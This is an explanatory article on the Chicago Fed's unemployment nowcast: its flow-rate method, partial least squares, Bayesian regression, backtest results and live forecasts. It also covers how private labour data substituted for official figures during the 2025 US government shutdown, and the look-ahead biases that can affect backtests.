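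$$u^*=\frac{s}{s+f}$$

Here $s$ is the job-separation rate, the share of employed people who become unemployed each month, and $f$ is the job-finding rate. Economists call $u^*$ the flow-consistent unemployment rate. If $s$ is 1.2%, $u^*$ is 4.4% when $f$ is 26% and 4.8% when $f$ is 24%.

A forecaster can use $u^*$ because it changes as soon as hiring or layoffs change, while the unemployment rate takes months to catch up. If $f$ had stayed at 26% and $s$ had risen from 1.2% to 1.3%, $u^*$ would also have risen to 4.8%. A tenth of a point on the separation rate has about the same effect as two points on the finding rate because people with jobs outnumber the unemployed by more than twenty to one.

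The Chicago Fed calculates both rates from totals in the Current Population Survey, using a method developed by the economist Robert Shimer. The job-finding rate is

$$f_t=-\ln\left(\frac{U_t-U_t^{\text{new}}}{U_{t-1}}\right)$$

where $U_t$ is the number of unemployed people in month $t$ and $U_t^{\text{new}}$ is the number who have been unemployed for less than five weeks. Suppose there were 7.0 million unemployed people last month and 7.0 million this month, of whom 1.6 million are new. The other 5.4 million must have been unemployed last month too, so 1.6 million of last month's total, or 23%, have left unemployment. The logarithm turns this into a rate of 0.26, which allows for people leaving at any time during the month. The separation rate is then the value of $s_t$ that makes this equation hold:

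$$u_t=e^{-(s_t+f_t)}\,u_{t-1}+\left(1-e^{-(s_t+f_t)}\right)\frac{s_t}{s_t+f_t}$$

In words, this month's unemployment rate is a weighted average of last month's rate and the level at which the flows balance.

This method has only two groups, the employed and the unemployed, so its rates also reflect moves into and out of the labour force. An unemployed person who stops looking for work leaves the unemployment count just like one who finds a job. The Chicago Fed publishes its estimate of $f$ as the "Hiring Rate for Unemployed Workers" and notes that it includes people who leave the labour force. Similarly, a graduate who starts looking for a first job raises the separation rate without having lost a job.

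### The thirteen inputs

The survey provides these flow rates only once a month, at the same time as the unemployment rate itself. To estimate them sooner, Brave and colleagues use 13 series:

| Kind of data | Series | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit claims | Initial claims and continuing claims, each as a share of the jobs that unemployment insurance covers | Department of Labor |
| Searches | Google Trends index for the "unemployment" topic | Google |
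| Job adverts | Two advert series, each divided by the number of private-sector jobs | Indeed and Lightcast, with job counts from ADP |
| Online surveys | Self-reported unemployment, lost pay and job search | Morning Consult |
| Household surveys | Share saying jobs are plentiful minus share saying they are hard to get | Conference Board |
| | Average chance of finding a job within three months minus chance of losing one within a year | New York Fed |
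| Employer survey | Last month's hiring rate and layoff rate | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Professional forecasts | Consensus forecast of the unemployment rate | Bloomberg |

Continuing claims count the people who keep claiming benefits after an initial claim. The employer survey is the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS). Brave and colleagues class six of the 13 as alternative data: the Google index, the two advert series and the three Morning Consult series.

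The model uses only the reference-week values of its weekly and daily series, because later layoffs can't affect the rate the Bureau is about to publish. When a reference-week value isn't out yet, the model uses the latest one available, usually from the week before.

JOLTS is the slowest source. Its figures often come out only days before the unemployment rate, so the bank may have to predict them from other data to produce its nowcast. These data include surveys of small firms and purchasing managers, announced job cuts, and hiring and departure rates that the company Revelio Labs derives from online professional profiles.

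The model starts in July 2008. Claims, the Google index and the Conference Board series have long histories, but most of the other nine inputs start in late 2020 or early 2021, after the largest rise in unemployment on record.

### Partial least squares

Thirteen predictors and a little over 200 months of data would suit ordinary regression if the predictors were less alike. But claims, searches and lost pay all rise when firms lay people off, so a regression can't tell which of them deserves the weight, and its coefficients can change wildly from one month to the next. Partial least squares avoids this by combining the predictors into a few factors. With one target, it works like this:

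1. Calculate how strongly each predictor moves with the target (their covariance).
2. Use these covariances as weights and add up the weighted predictors. The result is the first factor.
3. Regress the target on that factor.
4. Subtract from every predictor the part that the first factor explains, and repeat the steps on what is left to obtain a second factor.

Suppose the target is the separation rate, and its covariance is 0.8 with claims, 0.6 with searches and zero with job adverts, all in comparable units. The first factor is then 0.8 times claims plus 0.6 times searches. If claims are one unit above average in a given month and searches are two units above, the factor is 2.0. Job adverts have zero weight, so they don't affect this factor.

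Principal components, which the Michigan Twitter index used, also compress many series into a few, but without using the target. If half the predictors shared a movement unrelated to jobs, the first principal component might mostly reflect that movement, while partial least squares would give it little weight.

The Chicago Fed forecasts two rates, the finding rate and the separation rate, so it uses the combinations of predictors that move most closely with combinations of the two rates. Two of these combinations, or factors, explain about 90% of the variation in the 13 predictors and about 70% of the variation in the two rates. Brave and colleagues found that more factors added very little.

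Claims, searches and lost pay are linked mainly to separations, while job adverts, the two household surveys and the JOLTS hiring rate are linked mainly to job finding. Initial claims, continuing claims, the Google index and the Conference Board's question about jobs account for roughly 80% of the variation the model explains in the predictors.

The estimated flow rates are much smoother than the survey's. Brave and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the survey's monthly flows contain a lot of sampling error. The flow-consistent rate they calculate from the estimates has a correlation of 0.98 with the official unemployment rate, and the monthly changes in the two have a correlation of 0.95. The jump in unemployment in April 2020 probably inflates the second figure, as the pandemic inflated the correlations of the CARTS indicators.

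### Fewer hires or more layoffs?

Because the model estimates both job finding and separations, the bank can calculate how much each contributes to a change in unemployment. In the Chicago Fed's *A Closer Look at the “Low-Hire, Low-Fire” Labor Market* (2026), the flow-consistent rate rises by about a percentage point between January 2023 and February 2026. Almost 80% of the increase came from lower job finding and the rest from more separations. In a typical recession, by contrast, a jump in layoffs is often an early sign of rising unemployment.

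Low benefit claims in the public data held the estimated separation rate down, while the private layoff data pushed it up from the second half of 2024. The bank suggests that some people who lose their jobs don't claim benefits because they are ineligible or unwilling, and mentions recent graduates, undocumented workers and office staff with severance pay. Some of them might still report being out of work in an anonymous online survey.

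Another possible explanation is that the model counts some of the weakness in hiring as separations. Several of the private series measure how easy it is to find a job, and the estimate of each flow depends on all 13 series. It isn't yet possible to tell whether this is happening, because most of the private series don't cover any recession from its start.

### From the flow rates to a forecast

The last step converts a change in the flow-consistent rate into a change in the official one:

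$$\Delta U_t=\alpha+\beta\,\Delta u^*_t+\varepsilon_t \qquad\qquad \hat U_t=U_{t-1}+\Delta\hat U_t$$

$U_t$ is now the official unemployment rate, $\Delta$ is the change since the previous reference week, and $\hat U_t$ is the forecast. The bank estimates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with a Bayesian regression, which starts from a belief about the coefficients, called a prior, and updates it using the data. The average monthly change in unemployment is close to zero over long periods, so the bank's prior puts both coefficients near zero. If the data had no influence, the forecast would be no change in unemployment.

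A simplified example shows how a prior works. Suppose the data alone give an estimate of 0.8 for $\beta$, with a standard error of 0.1, and the prior is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. The Bayesian estimate is an average of 0.8 and zero, weighted by the inverse of their squared uncertainties. The weights are 100 for the data and 25 for the prior, so the estimate is (100 × 0.8 + 25 × 0)/125 = 0.64. If the flow-consistent rate rises by 0.10 percentage points and the last published rate was 4.30%, the forecast is 4.36%. Ridge regression shrinks coefficients in the same way.

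The bank's actual prior applies to the fit of the whole regression. Under the prior in the Chicago Fed's *Blending Traditional and Alternative Labor Market Data with CHURN* (2025), which describes a forerunner of the model, changes in the flow-consistent rate were expected to explain only 1.5% of the variation in changes in the unemployment rate. With such a sceptical prior, it takes strong evidence to move the estimate far from no change, and spring 2020 provided it. Large movements count for much more than small ones in a regression, so since then the estimate of $\beta$ has probably depended mostly on a few months of the pandemic.

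The forecast adds the predicted change to the last published rate, so it carries over that rate's sampling error. If sampling error made last month's rate 0.1 points too high, the forecast will be about 0.1 points too high as well. The gap between the official rate and the smoother flow-consistent rate might reveal such an error, but the model uses only changes, not the gap. Brave and colleagues present this as a convenience, since the two rates can differ for a while for other reasons.

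For each forecast, the bank also publishes two ranges that should contain the official rate 50% and 68% of the time. It adjusts their width according to the size of the model's past errors, a technique called conformal inference. For example, if the official rate had fallen outside the 68% range in half of past months, the bank would need to widen that range. In the test described below, the ranges contained the official rate about as often as they should.

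For the first release, the Chicago Fed (2025) forecast an unchanged unemployment rate of 4.32% for September 2025. It put the chance of a rise of 0.2 points or more at 16.9% and considered a rise of 0.1 points slightly more likely than a fall of 0.1 points. The published rate rose from 4.3% to 4.4%.

### The test on past data

Brave and colleagues ran a pseudo-real-time test of the final version of the forecast on January 2018 to March 2026. They left out the last quarter of 2025, when the government shutdown interrupted official data, so the test covers 96 months. The errors are in percentage points:

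| Forecast | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.30 | 1.13 |
| Bloomberg consensus | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Chicago Fed model, revised official data | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Chicago Fed model, unrevised official data | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Model without the consensus | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Model without the consensus, claims and JOLTS | 0.27 | 0.98 |

The full model's MAE is 36% lower than the consensus forecast's and 52% lower than the no-change forecast's. Its RMSE is 67% and 79% lower, respectively. All four differences are statistically significant.

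The unrevised version is fairer because it uses the unemployment survey, claims and JOLTS data as forecasters first saw them. Its MAE is almost the same as the revised version's, but its RMSE is nearly 30% higher, which suggests that revisions helped most in the months with the largest errors. Its RMSE is still 57% below the consensus forecast's.

The forecast still benefits from some hindsight. It uses the current versions of the private series, cut off at each forecast date, and the researchers chose the 13 series knowing how well they had tracked the labour market. They also measured all errors against the unemployment rate as it stood in April 2026. Professional forecasters try to predict the first published figure, so later changes to the seasonal adjustment count against them. These changes are usually small and can't explain an RMSE gap of 0.4 points, but they could matter in calm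 months, when forecasts differ by only a few hundredths of a point.

The gains come almost entirely from the pandemic. Brave and colleagues also tested when one forecast was more accurate than another. The model was significantly more accurate than the consensus and the no-change forecast for just under two years of the pandemic period, and statistically no different from them the rest of the time. The advantage may have been even shorter, because the researchers calculated their running error measures over 24-month windows. If the test used the same window, a few very large errors in spring 2020 would have affected the result for two years.

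The forerunner, CHURN, had the same weakness. From January 2018 to April 2025, its MAE was 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the consensus and 0.31 for a no-change forecast. The current model adds three inputs (Lightcast job adverts, lost pay and the New York Fed survey) and has an MAE of 0.14. Over roughly 90 months, that improvement of 0.06 points reduces the total error by more than five points. The error in calm months could not have been reduced that much, so most of the improvement must come from 2020, which the researchers had already seen when they revised the model.

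The test of the model's probabilities raises a similar doubt. Brave and colleagues used the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the absolute error to forecasts of a range of outcomes and rewards both accuracy and precision. The model's average score was about 0.11 points, some 65% better than a no-change benchmark's. The benchmark based its uncertainty on the standard deviation of past monthly changes. If its sample began in 2008, like the model's, the jump of April 2020 alone would have pushed that standard deviation to about 0.9 points. The benchmark's range of likely outcomes would then have been far too wide in every calm month that followed, making it easy to beat.

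### What happens when data are removed

The model does more than repeat the consensus forecast, which is one of its 13 inputs. Without that input, its MAE rises from 0.14 to 0.18 and its RMSE from 0.24 to 0.44, but these errors are still 21% and 38% lower than the consensus forecast's. The other 12 series, which include claims and searches, therefore contain information that professional forecasters missed, at least in the pandemic. But the errors do rise, so the forecasters also knew things that the other series did not contain.

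When Brave and colleagues removed the two claims series and the two JOLTS series as well, leaving six alternative series and two household surveys, the model lost most of its accuracy. It was worse than the consensus by 18% on MAE and 36% on RMSE, and only 11% to 13% more accurate than the no-change forecast. The model therefore needs its official data to forecast well, and claims, which have been available weekly for decades, matter more than JOLTS.

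This result is weaker evidence against alternative data than it appears, because the errors of 2020 dominate the comparison and the Indeed, Lightcast and Morning Consult series mostly begin too late to have helped then. When the bank tested CHURN, it left out the Indeed and Morning Consult data until January 2021, so the model had to predict the largest rise in unemployment on record mainly from Google searches and household surveys. Searches were useful that spring, but their link to job loss had been estimated on much calmer years. Nobody knows how well online job adverts and weekly surveys would predict unemployment at the start of a recession.

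Brave and colleagues don't report the most informative experiment, a version that keeps claims, JOLTS and the consensus but drops the six alternative series. Without it, we can't tell from their results how much the alternative data improve on a forecast made with official data and the consensus. The improvement could be close to zero in calm months. It is likely to be larger in a crisis, although in 2020 it would have come almost entirely from the Google data.

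CHURN's designers picked out three months in which the professional consensus was near or beyond the edge of the model's 68% range: May 2022, January 2023 and December 2023. The official rate was closer to the model's forecast in two of them. Three cases are too few to prove anything, but a longer list would be a good test, because a nowcast is useful to someone who already has the consensus forecast only when the two differ.

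### The forecasts since the launch

The forecasts the bank has published since September 2025 were made without hindsight. Two articles from MNI, a financial news service, report advance estimates: *New Chicago Fed Indicators Show Steady Unemployment In Sept* and *Chicago Fed U/E Rate Nowcast Looks For Marginal Dip In January*. Burns (2025), in *US unemployment rate rounds up to 4.4% in October, Chicago Fed estimates*, gives the forecast for October, which has no official rate because of the shutdown. investingLive's *Chicago Fed unemployment tracker 4.44% vs 4.46% prior* (2025) and Bitpush's *Chicago Fed Expects Unemployment Rate to Remain Stable at 4.6% in December* report the next two forecasts. Newsquawk's *Chicago Fed Unemployment Rate Forecast (Feb 2026, Final)* (2026) covers February, and MNI's *Chicago Fed Unemployment Estimate Sees Rounded 4.5% In March* covers March. Eastmoney's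 Chinese newswire item *芝加哥联储美国8月失业率初步预测为4.1%* (2026) gives the advance estimate for August.

Most of the official rates and consensus forecasts come from MNI's employment reports for September (MNI, 2025), November (MNI, 2025), and February and March (Cooper, *U.S. Employment Insight*, 2026). The St. Louis Fed gives the official rates for December and January. Stock Events' *United States Unemployment Rate February 2026* (2026) gives the consensus for February, and WTTW News' *US Hiring Slows and Unemployment Ticks Higher* (2026) gives the official rate for August.

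| Month | Chicago Fed forecast (%) | Consensus (%) | Previous published rate (%) | New published rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 4.32 (advance) | 4.3 | 4.32 | 4.44 |
| October 2025 | 4.36 | – | 4.32 | none |
| November 2025 | 4.44 | 4.5 | 4.44 | 4.56 |
| December 2025 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.56 | 4.38 |
| January 2026 | 4.35 (advance) | 4.4 | 4.38 | 4.28 |
| February 2026 | 4.27 | 4.3 | 4.28 | 4.44 |
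| March 2026 | 4.49 | 4.4 | 4.44 | 4.26 |
| August 2026 | 4.1 (advance) | – | – | 4.1 |

The August forecast was correct to one decimal place. In the six earlier months with an official rate, the bank's forecast missed by about 0.16 percentage points on average, the no-change forecast by 0.14 and the consensus by 0.12. The consensus was closer than the bank in November, December and March, and the bank was closer in January. The shutdown affected the November and December surveys, and without those two months all three average errors are between 0.13 and 0.15 points. Two of the bank's six forecasts are advance versions, and the final ones may have been slightly more accurate.

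This fits the finding that the model ties with its rivals in normal times, and it also follows from the model's design. All six forecasts were within about 0.05 points of the previous published rate, so the bank was in effect forecasting almost no change. The official rate moved by 0.10 to 0.18 points each time, less than the 0.21 points needed for statistical significance, so much of what the model failed to predict may have been sampling error.

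MNI's *Chicago Fed Suggests Small Unemployment Uptick In October* quotes the bank's estimate that the model's average one-month margin of error over the previous four years was 0.09 points. Five of the six errors were nevertheless larger than that. Six months is too short to show whether the model has become less accurate, but the 0.09 estimate came from reconstructed past forecasts, and models usually do somewhat worse on live ones.

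The forecast for March 2026 had the largest error, and its inputs conflicted. Cooper reports that the JOLTS hiring rate for February had dropped from 3.37% to 3.06%, its lowest since January 2011, and that the Conference Board's measure of how easy it is to find a job was barely above a five-year low. Both were signs of higher unemployment. New claims for benefits, at 202,000 in the last week of March, were a sign of a healthy labour market. The model started from February's published rate of 4.44%, which had jumped by 0.16 points and may have been too high because of sampling error. The model forecast a small rise to 4.49%.

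The published unemployment rate fell to 4.26%. The number of unemployed people fell by 332,000, but employment in the same survey also fell, by 64,000, and the labour force shrank by 396,000. Much of the improvement therefore came from people who had stopped looking for work, a change that is hard to detect in data on claims, job adverts and hiring. Only 63.9% of households answered the survey, the lowest response rate in its history.

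## Private data when official figures are missing

On 1 October 2025, eight days after the Chicago Fed launched its unemployment forecast, the US government ran out of funding and most federal statistical work stopped. The shutdown lasted 43 days. Forecasters, investors and the Federal Reserve normally use private data as an early guide to the official figures, but during the shutdown they had to use it as a replacement.

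### What was late and what never came

| Figure | Planned release | Actual release |
|---|---|---|
| Payrolls and unemployment rate, September | 3 October | 20 November |
| Retail sales, September | Mid-October | 25 November |
| Job openings and hiring (JOLTS), September | 4 November | 9 December, with October's |
| Payrolls, October | 7 November | 16 December, with November's |
| Unemployment rate, October | 7 November | Never |
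| Payrolls and unemployment rate, November | 5 December | 16 December |

Most of these dates come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revised news release dates following the 2025 lapse in appropriations*, and the actual date for retail sales comes from Semafor's *New US government data to clarify murky economic picture* (2025). One important figure, the consumer price index for September, came out on 24 October, only nine days late, as Bloomberg's *How the Shutdown Has Cut Off Key Data Guiding the Fed* (2025) reported.

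When the Fed's rate-setting committee met on 28 and 29 October, the latest unemployment rate was for a week in mid-August. By its next meeting, on 9 and 10 December, the lag had grown to about three months, because the latest rate was September's.

October 2025 is the first month without an unemployment rate since the series began in January 1948, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond article *Phantom Figures* (O'Trakoun, 2025). The Bureau of Labor Statistics could still collect October's job counts in November because firms keep payroll records. But interviewers can't run the household survey after the fact, former Bureau head Erika McEntarfer explained (Associated Press, *Labor Department won't release full October jobs report*, 2025). Few people could say in late November how they had looked for work in mid-October.

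The gap also made November's rate less precise. Households answer the survey for four months, leave it for eight and return for four more. This rotation continued even though nobody had interviewed October's new households, so a quarter of the November sample was answering for the first time, twice the usual share. First interviews take longer and usually happen in person. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* reports a November response rate of 64.0%, a record low at the time, compared with an average of 68.4% over the previous 12 months.

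Only half of the households in the September sample were also in the November sample, compared with the usual three quarters from one month to the next. The smaller overlap, fewer responses, and a gap of two months between surveys instead of one raised the change needed for statistical significance from 0.21 to 0.26 percentage points. The estimated unemployment rate rose by 0.12 points, from 4.44% in September to 4.56% in November, so even after the government reopened, nobody could be confident that unemployment had gone up.

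### What people used instead

Within days of the shutdown, the investment firm Apollo Global Management published 75 pages of charts from private sources. To track consumer spending, it suggested restaurant reservations, hotel occupancy, and attendance at cinemas and Broadway shows, according to Axios' *How to measure the economy when the government isn't doing it* (2025). These measures include only leisure, so card indices such as CARTS covered more of consumer spending.

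There were more sources on jobs:

| Source | Records | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | Payrolls that ADP processes | About 26 million workers, a fifth of the private workforce |
| Revelio Labs | Online professional profiles, job adverts and layoff notices | Over 100 million profiles, about two thirds of people with jobs |
| Gusto | Payrolls that Gusto processes | Over 400,000 small businesses |
| Homebase | Work schedules and time clocks | Hourly workers at small businesses, many of them restaurants and shops |
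| Indeed | Job adverts | Employers that advertise on the site |
| State claims data | Applications for unemployment benefits | People who lose an insured job and claim |

The ADP, Revelio and Gusto figures come from *Public and Private Labor Market Data*, a 2026 Richmond Fed brief by the economist Claudia Macaluso.

ADP's records are the most direct measure of employment in the table, because they show whom an employer paid and how much. But its clients are not typical, since ADP has historically had few firms with under 50 employees, a gap that Gusto's figures fill. Gusto published its first monthly jobs report during the shutdown and estimated that small businesses lost 5,900 jobs in October.

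Revelio uses machine learning to sort the job titles and employers in people's online profiles into standard categories. Its data cover far more workers than the Bureau's payroll survey, which covers 27% of jobs, but many cooks and cleaners have no profile, and someone who has been laid off may not update theirs for months.

Homebase records hours as well as jobs, so its data can show restaurants cutting shifts before they cut staff, but the data include almost nothing about salaried office workers. Indeed's job adverts measure demand for workers rather than employment. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's *New England Economic Conditions through November 18, 2025* (2025) used Indeed's index in place of the missing survey of job openings.

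Official data on state unemployment claims remained available because the states collect them and kept sending their counts to the Department of Labor, which posted them in a public database. Goldman Sachs seasonally adjusted the counts and estimated 224,000 initial claims for the week ending 27 September, slightly more than the week before, according to Allwork.Space's *With Jobs Report Missing, U.S. Economists and the Fed Read Between the Lines* (2025).

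### What the official figures later showed

The table compares private estimates of the monthly change in jobs with official figures. The September estimates are from MNI's *US Macro Review* (2025), and the direction of the October estimates is from The Economist's *America's government shutdown exposes cracks in economic data, markets, and policymaking*. The official figures are from the December 2025 and February 2026 releases of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation*.

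| Source | September 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ADP (private firms only) | −32,000 | Rise |
| Carlyle, an investment firm | +17,000 | – |
| Revelio | +60,000 | Fall |
| Official, private firms, as of December | +104,000 | +52,000 |
| Official, private firms, as of February | About +67,000 | About +14,000 |
| Official, all employers, as of December | +108,000 | −105,000 |
| Official, all employers, as of February | +76,000 | −140,000 |

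(The February release doesn't list September and October for private firms. The two values here follow from the three-month averages it gives.)

For September, Revelio estimated that employment had risen and ADP estimated that it had fallen, a difference of 92,000 jobs. The first official figure, a gain of 119,000, was higher than any of the private estimates, and Revelio's was the closest.

In October the two companies disagreed again. ADP, which does not count government workers, reported a rise in employment, in line with the official increase at private firms. Revelio reported a fall, which matches the official total. Federal employment fell by 162,000 that month, mostly because people who had accepted a resignation offer earlier in the year came off the payroll. No one comparing the two estimates in November 2025 could tell how much of the disagreement came from government jobs.

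Some of ADP's apparent error was an error in the official figures. In November, ADP estimated an average gain of 6,500 jobs a month for September and October. The Bureau's December figures showed a gain of 78,000 a month for private firms, more than 70,000 higher. The February revision lowered the official average to about 40,000, which cut the gap by about half.

None of the sources in the first table measures the unemployment rate. Macaluso explains that a company with payroll or job-search data can't easily identify people who are out of work or tell which of them are still looking for a job.

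The closest substitute was the insured unemployment rate, the share of workers covered by unemployment insurance who are claiming benefits. O'Trakoun found that it had historically moved with the official rate. In the autumn of 2025 the insured rate stayed at 1.3%, which suggested a stable labour market, while the official rate rose from 4.4% in September to 4.6% in November. O'Trakoun suggests that the insured rate missed new workers, who haven't yet earned the right to benefits, and the longest-unemployed, who have used theirs up.

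The official rise also shrank later, when the Bureau's annual revision lowered November's rate from 4.6% to 4.5%. A straight line between the first published rates for September and November would put October at 4.50%. The Chicago Fed forecast 4.36%, and there is no way to find out which estimate was closer.

### How the Federal Reserve used private data

The Fed had less private data than usual when the shutdown began. Since at least 2018, ADP had given it anonymised payroll records for free, and Fed economists used them to build a weekly measure of employment. ADP stopped in late August 2025, shortly after Fed governor Christopher Waller cited the data in a speech. Roytburg (2025) reported in *The Fed just lost a key data feed on the job market* that Fed chair Jerome Powell had asked ADP to restore access.

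ADP did not explain its decision. Erica Groshen, another former head of the Bureau, suggested to Roytburg that the company might have found a flaw in its data or worried about how the arrangement looked to clients and shareholders. ADP kept publishing its national employment report, so the Fed could still see the headline number after losing access to the detailed records.

At the October meeting, members of the rate-setting committee said they were relying on private data, the remaining official data and reports from business contacts, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2025). Several thought these sources still gave useful signals, but a number of others said the lack of official spending data made it hard to judge how strong the economy was. The committee cut interest rates by a quarter of a point.

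In MNI's *Rough Transcript of Powell's Press Conference on Oct. 29, 2025* (2025), Powell says that private data don't replace government data, but that the Fed would probably notice any large change in the economy even without the official figures. He compares setting policy in these conditions to driving in fog, where the sensible response is to slow down.

On 10 October, Waller described private sources such as ADP as "not really representative", according to Bloomberg's *Waller Says Job Market Biggest Concern, Payrolls Likely Negative* (2025). But by 17 November, Waller (2025) argued in *The Case for Continuing Rate Cuts* that the data gave an "imperfect but perfectly actionable picture" and supported another rate cut in December. He pointed to weak ADP job counts, falling job adverts on Indeed, a rise in continuing claims and surveys showing that jobs were getting harder to find.

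The revised official figures support part of Waller's case. Waller had said that employment probably fell between May and August 2025, although the official figures at the time showed a small gain. After the February revision, they show a loss of 13,000 jobs over those four months. However, Waller had relied partly on the Bureau's own preview of its revisions, so the accuracy of his estimate is only partly due to private data.

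Powell, Waller and Thomas Barkin, the president of the Richmond Fed, agreed that private data could reveal a large change, though Barkin called the data less definitive and less well calibrated than official figures. No large change happened that autumn, so the shutdown did not test whether private data would have caught one. For smaller changes, the private data were inconsistent, with some sources showing that employment rose in September and others that it fell.

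### How closely the series agree

Macaluso cites a longer comparison, a 2025 analysis by Drew DeSilver, that found only a modest correlation between the monthly employment changes reported by ADP and by the Bureau. Differences in coverage and in the timing of revisions explain some of the disagreement.

Job adverts match official data more closely. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, built its *Data accountability dashboard* during the shutdown. The dashboard shows a strong correlation between Indeed's adverts and the official count of job openings. Large swings in hiring that appear in both series probably explain much of the correlation, as the pandemic did for the card indicators in CARTS.

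Even a perfect record of job adverts would not match the official count, because the two define an opening differently. The official survey counts only jobs that could start within 30 days, a rule from the early 2000s. Macaluso compared it with records from a large job site, covering over 130 million applications. Those records include openings with any start date, but only if at least one person applied. The site also updates its software as recruiting changes, so its figures for different years aren't fully comparable. The official survey has kept its definition, so it is somewhat dated but consistent over time.

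In the Boston Fed's *How Closely Do Public and Private Labor Market Data Align* (2026), Nick Hall and Osborne Jackson compared official data with data from ADP, Indeed and Revelio. The private series generally matched the official ones less well for New England and its states than for the whole country.

Hall and Jackson found limited evidence for two causes. The sources use different methods of seasonal adjustment, and they may assign jobs to different states. A person who lives in New Hampshire and works in Massachusetts could count in either state, depending on whether a source records the home or the workplace. This makes no difference nationally, but it can change the result in a region of small states. This is a serious limitation because private data are most attractive for local estimates, where official surveys have few respondents.

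### Why private series depend on official ones

ADP adjusts its job counts once a year to match the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, which draws on tax records and covers over 95% of US jobs. Macaluso notes that many private estimates use Bureau of Labor Statistics data for this kind of benchmarking, for weighting, or for checking results. If the official data disappeared, the private series would continue, but their errors would build up.

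Suppose ADP assumes that employment grows at the same rate at its clients as at other private firms, when it actually grows 0.02 percentage points a month faster at its clients. With about 135 million private jobs, ADP would overestimate monthly growth by roughly 27,000 jobs, which is too little to notice. After a year without a benchmark, its estimate of the number of jobs would be about 324,000 too high. Random monthly errors of the same size would partly cancel out, leaving a typical error of about 94,000 after a year.

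The private estimates of September and October 2025 show how well such data work for a few weeks after the official figures stop. The 43-day shutdown was too short to be much of a test of a longer gap, because ADP still had its previous benchmark and the next release of the tax-record count was only 16 days late. Private estimates would probably be worse after two years without official figures.

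A longer gap occurred during the Depression of the 1930s, when the United States had no official monthly unemployment rate. *Private-sector estimates of unemployment in the 1930s*, a 2026 article in the Bureau's journal, reviews the figures that private organisations produced instead. Trade unions and business groups typically started from the 1930 census, estimated how much the labour force had grown since then and subtracted an estimate of employment. Small errors in either estimate caused large errors in the difference, and the resulting unemployment figures could differ by millions of people. In 1940 the government began the monthly household survey that became the Current Population Survey.

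### Problems with the official figures

The official figures have serious problems too. The household survey's response rate was still only 64.3% in January 2026, partly because of severe winter weather, and it fell to a new low in March.

Payroll figures have needed large corrections. In February 2026 the Bureau lowered its estimate of the number of jobs in March 2025 by 898,000, after comparing it with the tax records. Job growth over the preceding year had been overstated by about 75,000 a month on average. Before seasonal adjustment, the revision was 0.5% of all jobs, compared with an average of 0.2% over the previous ten years. It also reduced job growth for 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, which the Washington Examiner's *Payroll jobs number revised down by over a million for 2025* reports as a drop from roughly 50,000 jobs a month to 15,000.

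New firms are one source of such errors. A survey can't include a business that has just opened, so the Bureau uses a model to estimate jobs gained from openings and lost from closures. Since January 2026 it has updated this model every month with information from the current sample, so that its estimates reflect economic changes sooner.

Revisions also became a political issue. The July 2025 jobs report, published on 1 August, cut the estimate of average job growth in the second quarter from 150,000 a month to 64,000. President Trump then fired McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau, and alleged manipulation without offering evidence, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. Most revisions are routine, but an agency that feared punishment for bad news might hesitate to publish them.

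The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that budget and staff cuts had also made it harder for the Bureau to collect and analyse data. Equitable Growth's *The status of U.S. labor market data amid the government shutdown* notes that the Bureau's funding had already fallen sharply in recent years.

The Economic Policy Institute now keeps its dashboard running as a check on any future manipulation of official data. Private series could probably expose a large deception, such as steady reported growth during a deep recession, but not a small one. ADP's and Revelio's estimates differed by 92,000 jobs in September 2025, so a false addition of 50,000 to the official figure would have gone unnoticed. A private series benchmarked to false official data would also eventually include the same error. State claims data would be a better check because the Bureau doesn't produce them.

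### Combining private and official data

Some economists propose incorporating private data into official statistics. Macaluso cites a 2022 book chapter in which Tomaz Cajner, Leland Crane and colleagues found that combining ADP's records with the Bureau's payroll survey gave a more accurate real-time estimate of employment than either source alone.

As with averaging several models, combining the two sources reduces only the errors they don't share, and both can miss new firms. Combining them also wouldn't replace the tax-record count, which shows how wrong each has been.

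The Bureau already uses some outside data in the consumer price index, which helped during the shutdown. It couldn't go back and survey October's prices, but it could still obtain most of the data that come from other sources, so it published a few October price indices, though not the overall one.

The main obstacle to wider use is access. Groshen said that companies can withdraw their data at any time unless clear rules or long-term agreements prevent it. ADP withdrew its data in August 2025, so an official payroll figure that depended on it would have been disrupted a month before the shutdown began.

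Groshen proposed that Congress fund the Bureau for several years at a time so that it could keep working through a shutdown. Combining data sources would have improved the payroll figures for October 2025, but only funding for the interviewers would have produced an unemployment rate.

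## How accuracy is tested, and why it may not last

On past data, the Chicago Fed's unemployment forecast beat the professional consensus by a wide margin. In the first six months of live forecasts that could be checked against an official rate, it did no better than the consensus. Six months is too short to prove much, but nowcasting models often perform worse after strong early results. The Michigan Twitter index tracked unemployment claims for about three years and then drifted away from them. In some cases the test on past data overstated the model's accuracy, and in others the model was accurate until conditions changed.

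### Information from after the forecast date

Look-ahead bias can enter a test on past data at several points:

| Leak | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Revised official figures | The Chicago Fed model's RMSE is 0.24 with revised data and 0.31 with figures as first published | Use the vintage available on each date |
| Predictors chosen with hindsight | Search terms picked because they tracked unemployment during the test months | Fix the list before the test period begins |
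| Adjustments based on the whole series | Seasonal factors for 2015 that depend on data from 2020 | Recalculate them at every forecast date |
| Training texts from the test period | A classifier that learned from tweets about job loss in 2020 and then "predicted" claims for March 2020 | Train only on older texts |
| Outcomes dated after the forecast | A model in January 2020 that has already learned from April's unemployment rate | Drop the last months of training data |

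The last leak in the table is easy to cause by accident. Suppose a researcher wants to forecast unemployment six months ahead as of January 2020 and trains a model on every earlier month. Each training example pairs one month's predictors with the unemployment rate six months later, so the examples from August to December 2019 contain the rates for February to June 2020, including April's 14.8%. The researcher has to remove those five examples. Gogas includes a setting for this in a forecasting program, but the user has to switch it on.

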